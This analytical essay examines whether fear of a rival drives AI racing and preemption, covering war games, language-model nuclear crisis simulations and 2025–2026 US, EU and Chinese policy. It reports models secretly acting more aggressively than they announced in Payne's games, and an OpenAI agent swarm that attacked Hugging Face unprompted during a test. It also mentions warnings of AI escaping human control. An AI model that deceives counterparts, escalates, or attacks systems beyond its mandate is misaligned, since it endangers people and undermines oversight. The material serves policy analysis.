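Fear of nuclear war held players back in an exercise that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American policy institute, ran in October 2025. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes the scenario, which is set in 2030 and introduces nuclear escalation three weeks into a war between the United States and China. The American side was at first reluctant to risk escalation and lost the conventional war. Keay and Peters call this reluctance counterproductive. The exercise is reasonable evidence that experts hesitate when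 nuclear weapons are involved, but weaker evidence that hesitation loses wars, because the outcome also depends on the organisers' assumptions about weapons and forces.

In table-top exercises, European officials found it hard to act against an AI company for reasons unrelated to a rival's lead. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Restraining the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and acting against a national asset. Officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with close allies or more widely, including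 with possible adversaries. A real government that declines to restrain a company it has backed might cite foreign competition when its main concern is money or embarrassment.

In another exercise, on 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, describes how each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that manages cargo. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

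The agent first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. As the Americans changed their defences, it moved to logistics software and then to the data used in that software's decisions. It aimed to delay American mobilisation and leave Washington unsure whether a war had begun.

The members of Congress were choosing what to defend, so the game doesn't show how often they would strike first, wait or contact Beijing. CSIS thinks it shows how well a trained agent can mimic the Chinese government. This claim is hard to judge, because an agent trained on past Chinese operations will produce moves that resemble them, and nobody knows what Beijing would do in the same crisis.

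RAND's exercises do not provide such a rate either. RAND designed them to find out what information, capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis, not to count how many would attack, delay or negotiate. Smith and colleagues say that RAND may look for trends once it has run a single scenario enough times. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far, so researchers may eventually be able to compare how different groups respond to the same threat.

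### Why players may not choose as leaders would

The RAND exercises last two hours and require no preparation. Israel's cabinet took three weeks to decide on war in 1967, and American officials spent more than a year considering an attack on China's nuclear sites. Players in a short game have much less time than real leaders to change their minds, consult allies or learn that a report was false.

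League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that war games also give players a strong bias towards action. Players want something to happen, and nobody dies if they choose badly, whereas a president who bombs a data centre might lose an election, an army or a city.

But a game can also make players too calm. They are in no real danger, so they do not feel the fear that might lead a government to act on a false alarm. Players also usually have to accept the scenario's premise, whereas a real president told that China would have AGI in 12 months might not believe it.

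Older games suggest that a bias towards action does not always prevail. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of American war games from 1958 to 1972, many of which included senior officials. Players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in scenarios where using them might have helped. These games are better evidence than most because some of the players would have advised a president in a real crisis, but they still show only how officials acted in a simulation.

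League and Dawson complain more generally that most war games have few runs and many uncontrolled differences. If one group attacks and another negotiates, the cause could be the scenario, the facilitator or one persuasive player. Survey experiments avoid much of this problem by giving many people the same story with one detail changed at random.

### Experiments with the public

The best-known survey experiment on preventive strikes is *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), by the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks. They told British and American adults that another country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and asked whether their own country should attack the other's nuclear sites. Some respondents read that the other country was a democracy, and others read that it was not.

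| | Support for attacking a non-democracy | Support for attacking a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 34% | 21% |
| **United States** | 53% | 42% |

Respondents considered democracies less threatening and thought attacking them was more immoral. The expected downsides of an attack and its chance of success explained little. These results fit Fuhrmann's finding that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons was on a non-democracy. They also suggest that Americans would object less to a strike on a Chinese AI programme than to one on a similar programme in a democracy.

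However, the respondents read that an attack could prevent the country from building a bomb, while the real attacks on Iraq and Iran had much less certain effects. They also did not have to weigh retaliation by a nuclear power. American support for bombing Chinese data centres could therefore be far below 53 per cent.

Public opinion matters only if leaders respond to it. Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether they do in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), partly by asking current and former members of Israel's parliament about a hypothetical crisis. The politicians were considerably more willing to use force when they were told that the public supported it. They were also only saying what they would do, though they had experience in office.

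Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) describes a 2018 survey experiment on how Americans viewed an AI arms race with China. Respondents read one of three short articles or none. One article urged the United States to stay ahead of China, another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to common humanity. All respondents then gave their views on investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and on cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

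The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on either view. The warning about war reduced support for more military investment by about a quarter. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies and supported both.

This is some evidence against the idea that the public will abandon restraint as soon as it hears that China might win. But all respondents, including those who read no article, had first been told that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that news. It also took place before most people had used a chatbot, and its questions were about arms spending and cooperation rather than domestic safety rules.

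In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Gallup did not vary the threat from a rival, so the survey does not show whether fear of China would reduce this support.

A laboratory experiment tests the fear of being struck first more directly. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi paired students in Japan, gave them some money and gave one or both of them a button. Pressing the button cost a little, took much more from the other player and removed that player's ability to strike back. If neither player attacked, both kept all their money. Students attacked far more often when both players had a button than when only they did.

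Nobody could profit by attacking, so the extra attacks seem to have come from fear rather than greed. In Schelling's model, rational players with these incentives would hold back unless they thought the other player was likely to attack anyway. Many of the students evidently expected an attack or did not want to risk one. But the players were strangers who could not talk to each other or meet again, whereas governments can usually do both.

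### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which can play many more games. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight simulated countries, all controlled by the same model, choose actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested sometimes escalated, even from a neutral start, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* presented this as a sign that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, but the study had no human players for comparison.

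Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a simulated accident occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one.

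| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| **Went at least as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike** | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 14%, only through accidents | 7% |
| **Won without a deadline** | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| **Won with a deadline** | 33% | 75% | 38% |

League and Dawson cite a higher figure, tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's simulations. The two figures are compatible, since a game can count towards the 95 per cent even if only one side used the weapons.

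The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were consistent in 72 to 75 per cent of turns and Gemini in only 50 per cent. Claude was most consistent when little was at stake, matching its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. In one game it played a declining power facing a rising one, announced a show of nuclear readiness and then threatened a strategic strike. Its written reasoning expressed a preventive motive, referring to its position as "the declining hegemon".

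Threats rarely had the effect that deterrence theory predicts. They led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and crises escalated faster when both sides believed each other's threats.

### What deadlines did

Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. This created preemption pressure, because a losing player had nothing to gain by waiting. GPT-5.2 changed the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its typical peak rose from 175 to 900.

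In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and often did less than it threatened. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it launched a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because of GPT-5.2's record of restraint. Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when it was close to victory and interpreted an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve.

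These games illustrate how a state's past caution can mislead its rival once the state thinks it is running out of time. But the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Some of those with deadlines concerned the survival of a regime or fear of a first strike, which might have made the models more aggressive anyway. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, though he thinks the deadlines explain most of the change.

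In Payne's 21 games, the models never used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis.

Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender during training, or may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may be another reason, because every match ended with a winner and a model that treated the crisis as a contest had little to gain from a compromise.

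League and Dawson found signs that the rules matter this much. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let each side set its own goals. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

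An extra weapon thus mattered less than a goal that players could not achieve by waiting. This resembles the theory of preemption pressure, in which strength alone does not lead to an attack. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference kept the first two versions peaceful. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a rival explanation, that the texts used to train models contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

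A larger set of simpler tests shows that models also differ greatly from each other. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short dilemmas, most written to fit standard games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The models missed the choice that was best for both sides together in 39 per cent of cases. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to cooperate 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. In a scenario about a race to build autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted limits and Grok accelerated.

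Grok's choice to race is not an error from a single country's point of view, because racing in a prisoner's dilemma gives a country a better result whatever its rival does. The stag hunt results are more worrying. In that game, a country does best by cooperating if it trusts its rival to do the same, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31 per cent of cases. Changes to the rules, such as adding a mediator, improved the models' results by up to 31 per cent.

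Gemini 3 Flash chose the cooperative option in 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but 85 per cent of stag hunts, so a single label such as "aggressive" would describe it badly.

### Models as advisers

A language model's choices are weak evidence of what a president or a general secretary would do. A model has no country to lose and no voters, and rewording its instructions can change its behaviour completely. Yet Lamparth and colleagues found that telling the models they represented pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so a simulated Chinese leader may not behave much like the real one. There are also newer models than the three in Payne's tournament, and they may play differently.

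The simulations are better evidence about the advice a leader might get from a model. Intelligence officers are already experimenting with such advice. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes an April 2025 game that paired six human players with AI agents, partly to learn what happens when conversational AI becomes a trusted partner. The false report in 2026 about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot that an analyst used in ordinary work.

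Even so, advising officials is a different task from playing a game. Officials might ask a model to list options or check an intelligence report, and they can reject its answer. A model that launches missiles to win a game might recommend patience when asked for a balanced assessment. But tired officials with an hour to decide might accept a recommendation without asking how the model reached it. Testing these possibilities would require games in which people make the decisions and some of them, chosen at random, receive a model's advice.

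Automation could also change how rivals interpret threats. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggest a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. A government that wanted to deter an attack on its AI programme might find this useful, but automating the threat would also make it harder to stop a mistake.

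Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game run with language models should influence military plans or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The same kind of model may both play a country and decide the results of its actions, so a bias towards escalation can enter twice. Matlin also warns of "decision laundering", in which an official who already wants to strike could run a simulation, get the answer the scenario was likely to produce, and present it as independent analysis. Matlin would use such games to look for failures in models that influence decisions, which doesn't require assuming that the models behave like people.

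## What governments and AI companies have done since 2025

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to hold back its progress. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, but that war was not about AI. Events since January 2025 therefore mostly provide evidence about the milder claim, that fear of a rival leads governments and companies to drop rules.

American officials cite China so often that the citation alone is weak evidence that fear of China led them to change a rule. More useful evidence is whether they wanted the change before they feared China's AI, whether the rule was slowing the work that matters in a race, and whether they also accept losses to keep China behind.

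### Federal rules in Washington

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made "global AI dominance" American policy but did not mention China.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but American stock markets did not react until 27 January. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the Democratic leader in the Senate soon told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". By then the order had already been revoked, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Fear of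 China may have made the repeal easier to defend, but probably did not cause it.

Competition became the main official argument later that year. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, an AI plan that promised to remove regulatory barriers. The plan also called for tests of advanced models for national security risks and for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so it did not treat every rule as a handicap. By June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing China getting ahead as the biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

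### State AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after objections that it would undo state protections for children and artists. Senators of both parties also worried about China, but that was not enough to persuade them to keep the ban.

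Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy".

Three days before signing it, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. A government that feared losing the race over a few state laws would presumably worry more about selling advanced chips to its rival. The administration argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That strategy makes sense in a long commercial contest, but not if one side will soon win decisively.

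Many of the threatened laws also had little to do with building advanced AI. Colorado's, for example, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies had an ordinary commercial reason to want one set of rules instead of fifty, and technology investors had put more than $100 million into a political campaign group that favoured a single set.

U.S. states kept enacting AI laws. California had passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one about a week after Trump's order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's practical effect depends on courts and Congress.

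### The Pentagon

A memorandum issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026 is a closer example of preemption pressure than any of the White House orders. Hegseth described military AI as a race that speed would win, and told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its users intend.) He gave officials power to waive internal requirements that no statute imposes, but left in place the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

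The memorandum concerned rules that actually slow military projects, such as approvals and limits on sharing data, and it openly accepted a danger in return for speed. Fear of a rival is therefore a more plausible cause of the memorandum than of the campaign against state laws, though Hegseth also wanted to cut bureaucracy for reasons unrelated to AI.

The memorandum also required officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI suppliers. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in late February Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Punishing one of the country's best AI developers seems at odds with trying to win a race. The Pentagon could argue that a supplier able to refuse an order is a weakness in wartime, but the dispute was mainly about whether the company or the government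 should set the limits.

The breach was also incomplete. By September, companies such as Anthropic were powering the government's adoption of advanced AI, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

### Europe's delay

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

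The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 to cut costs and make European companies more competitive, not for security reasons. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. Rivalry played a part, since an influential 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology. But the fear was of slower growth, not domination by a foreign army. The American government and American companies had also lobbied against Europe's digital rules.

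The same amendment added a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. European governments had evidently not turned against AI rules in general, despite their fear of falling behind.

### Companies that weakened their promises

Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance on 4 February 2025, eight days after the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the stock market. Announcing the change, two senior executives cited global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead AI development. Google had made the promise in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and it had since sought other military business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The timing fits both fear of China and interest in military contracts.

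Other companies have cited rivals of any nationality. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to announce any such change.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, which was to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument closely matches the reasoning in the race models. Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms at about the same time, so it was still keeping some promises that might lose it money.

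Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors for customers are American. A federal law that applied the same safety duties to all these companies would remove much of the competitive pressure, because none could gain by being less careful. Opposing such a law on the grounds that it would help China therefore also prolongs the domestic race.

### Chip controls

Fear of China has also led the United States to add rules, such as its restrictions since 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China. The second Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 but allowed them again in July. It later permitted sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes work by CNAS researchers Janet Egan and James Sanders, who argue that these sales threaten a key American advantage.

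The US government tightened its chip rules again on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older rules restricted where a chip could go, but a Chinese laboratory could still rent one in another country. If the Chinese laboratory Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

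The new rule is better evidence of real concern than a speech about winning, because chip makers and data centre owners lose business under it. But some American companies gain from it, because Chinese laboratories sell cheap models that compete with theirs. Anthropic had publicly asked for a crackdown on remote access two months earlier.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must keep their large lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that Chinese laboratories were making up for their shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

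Chip controls slow the rival rather than the country that imposes them, so they are not regulatory restraint. They may increase the rival's preemption pressure. China has so far answered such restrictions with economic measures. When the United States extended its export restrictions in September 2025 to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

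### The request about cryptography

The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found new weaknesses. The agency also asked them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to the report. This would slow American research, so it is an unusual case of security fears leading a government to seek limits on its own country's AI.

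In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The NSA's motive is unclear. It may fear that published results would help China read American messages, or it may want time to exploit the weaknesses itself. Helping the owners of vulnerable systems repair them would suggest the first motive. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country. If so, a pause would protect Americans only until somebody else found the same flaws.

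The request also shows why fear of a rival is not always a reason to move faster. A faster model helps its owner most, but a published way to break a widely used code helps everyone who can read it, including rivals.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for the AI industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

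The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's, to check that they keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

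Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. He does not propose to stop training models.

But he limits the slowdown in step two to the lead American companies have over Chinese ones. His reason is that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). This is an unusually clear example of fear of a rival limiting restraint.

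The American lead may be too short for the plan. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese laboratories advance at the Americans' old pace. The Chinese would catch up after a year, during which the Americans would have made what was six months' progress at their old pace. The slowdown would have gained six months, the length of the lead. British government testers estimate that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only four to seven months behind in cyber skills, so the lead alone would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

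That helps explain why the same essay calls for Washington to deny China chips and chip-making equipment. If Chinese laboratories fell further behind, American ones could slow down more without losing their lead. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, objects that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window" and bring on the conflict it was meant to prevent. He also asks what kind of lead Amodei has in mind, since a better model does not by itself produce drones, factories or trained soldiers.

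Other critics doubt that Anthropic should have so much influence over the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes a different interest to each supporter: Anthropic wants its safety methods to become the industry standard, OpenAI needs relief from enormous spending, and Elon Musk wants time to catch up. These motives are plausible, but the commentary infers them from each company's position without direct evidence.

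Anthropic gave six people from METR the promised access in October, and OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November. There has been no visible progress on limiting the pace of development itself. Leicht and Singer note that the industry had not agreed what "paced" development would mean, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, observes that neither of the companies it discusses had begun a formal pause. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

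The US government gave little help to AI companies that wanted to slow down. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's reply, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks Trump's instinct was right. Companies that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, and chatbot subscribers sued several of them on that ground six days after the essay appeared.

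Johnson did not rebut Amodei's argument, because Amodei had already limited the slowdown to what the American lead would allow. The dispute should have been about how long that lead was and whether anyone could measure it. Johnson also said companies could regulate themselves, which suggests he objected to regulation as well as to losing ground.

### Beijing's answer

China's first response was hostile. Its foreign ministry dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering". According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

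A state that accepts a limit while it is behind may never catch up, especially if its rival restricts its access to chips. The Soviet Union refused to accept such a limit on nuclear weapons when it was behind.

Chinese officials worry about AI too, though often about different dangers. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the subject the day after Amodei published his. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart.

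Singer expected China's position to change if its own companies saw dangerous behaviour in their models. Within two months, that position showed signs of changing. On 3 November the state planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

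The essay is not legally binding, and China has announced no limit on the speed of its own AI research. Its publication just before a summit also suggests a diplomatic purpose. The planned legislation is more credible because China already regulates chatbots and AI-generated content. Its leaders want to control the information the public gets from AI, so they have a reason to regulate it whatever the United States does.

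### Three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September agreement refers to a "next exchange" on AI, so officials had presumably begun discussing it by then. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' versions of that agreement, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology.

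| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November | Yes, from both |
| Channel for incidents, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Yes, from both |
| Guardrails, November | Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed | AI should be "always under human control" | No details |
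| Military decisions, November | Bessent said that humans must always be involved | No matching statement | None |

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a term for machines far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders agreed to use the name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without giving a specific definition.

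If a government's AI agents escaped and attacked a foreign network, for example, the government could use the channel to explain this before the victim retaliated. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But a channel helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

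The agreement on military decisions is the weakest of the four. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described it on American television after returning from Shenzhen, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and the White House published it. Requiring only human involvement is also a low standard, since people were involved throughout the mistake over the Chinese ship.

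None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. They took little political effort, and the leaders had other reasons to present the meetings as successes, including about $60 billion in tariff reductions and a trade truce that was due to expire in January. Still, two governments that believed they were in an all-out race would have little reason to discuss its dangers. The Shenzhen talks went ahead even though the new rule on remote access took effect that day.

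### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, American governments and companies may be giving up safety rules to beat a rival that isn't racing them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

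Rendall and colleagues find that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They suspect that some Americans believe the story of an AI race and others exaggerate it. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and profit from policies that favour AI. They also cite the H200 sales as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as though it were racing.

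Chinese policy has mainly encouraged people to use AI. A national plan from August 2025 set targets for spreading it through industry and public services, and a CNAS researcher quoted in *Sharper* describes this "diffusion agenda" as a government priority. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would be surprising if the state were seeking a decisive advantage.

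Some evidence points the other way. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence his company's goal. CNAS describes Chinese developers' campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, which suggests these developers badly want to catch up. But companies can have that ambition without their government sharing it, just as Amodei's wish to slow down is not American policy.

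China's shortage of chips makes it hard to tell whether it is unable or unwilling to race, so its decisions about chips it can buy are revealing. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again. They said they feared hidden flaws, and they also wanted to support domestic chip makers. A government that expected the next two or three years to decide which country would dominate the world would probably have taken the chips. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, although the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and Chinese companies were also obtaining better ones through smugglers and rented data centres.

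The *Qiushi* essay also weakened his argument. If Chinese leaders now believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, they have more reason both to want limits on it and to fear that the United States will get there first. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. American officials can reply that waiting for proof might leave them too little time to respond. That is a reason to watch China closely and protect a lead, but it does not show that a particular safety rule would cause the United States to lose that lead.

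### How to recognise fear of a rival as the cause

| Decision | Other likely motives | What would show that fear of a rival was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | A campaign promise, dislike of regulation | Papers from before July 2024 in which the planners worried about Chinese AI |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Compliance costs, political donors | Estimates of how much these laws slowed advanced AI, and exemptions for laws that did not |
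| Pentagon memorandum, January 2026 | Impatience with bureaucracy | Waivers concentrated on weapons where intelligence found China ahead |
| EU delay, 2026 | Costs, late standards, American lobbying | Security assessments that influenced the new dates |
| Google's and Anthropic's changed promises | Military contracts, customers, domestic competitors | A willingness to restore the promises if rivals accepted the same limits |
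| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Protection of American AI companies, leverage in trade talks | Refusal to trade the rule away for economic concessions |
| NSA request, December 2026 | Keeping weaknesses for its own use | Prompt help for defenders, and evidence that rivals were close to the same results |

Some of this evidence may stay secret for decades, but the rule on remote access provides an earlier test. If it works as Moonshot fears, the American lead should grow. Officials who resisted safety rules only because the lead was short would then have less reason to do so, and Amodei's reasoning would allow a longer slowdown. If officials keep resisting after that, fear of China was probably not why they resisted.
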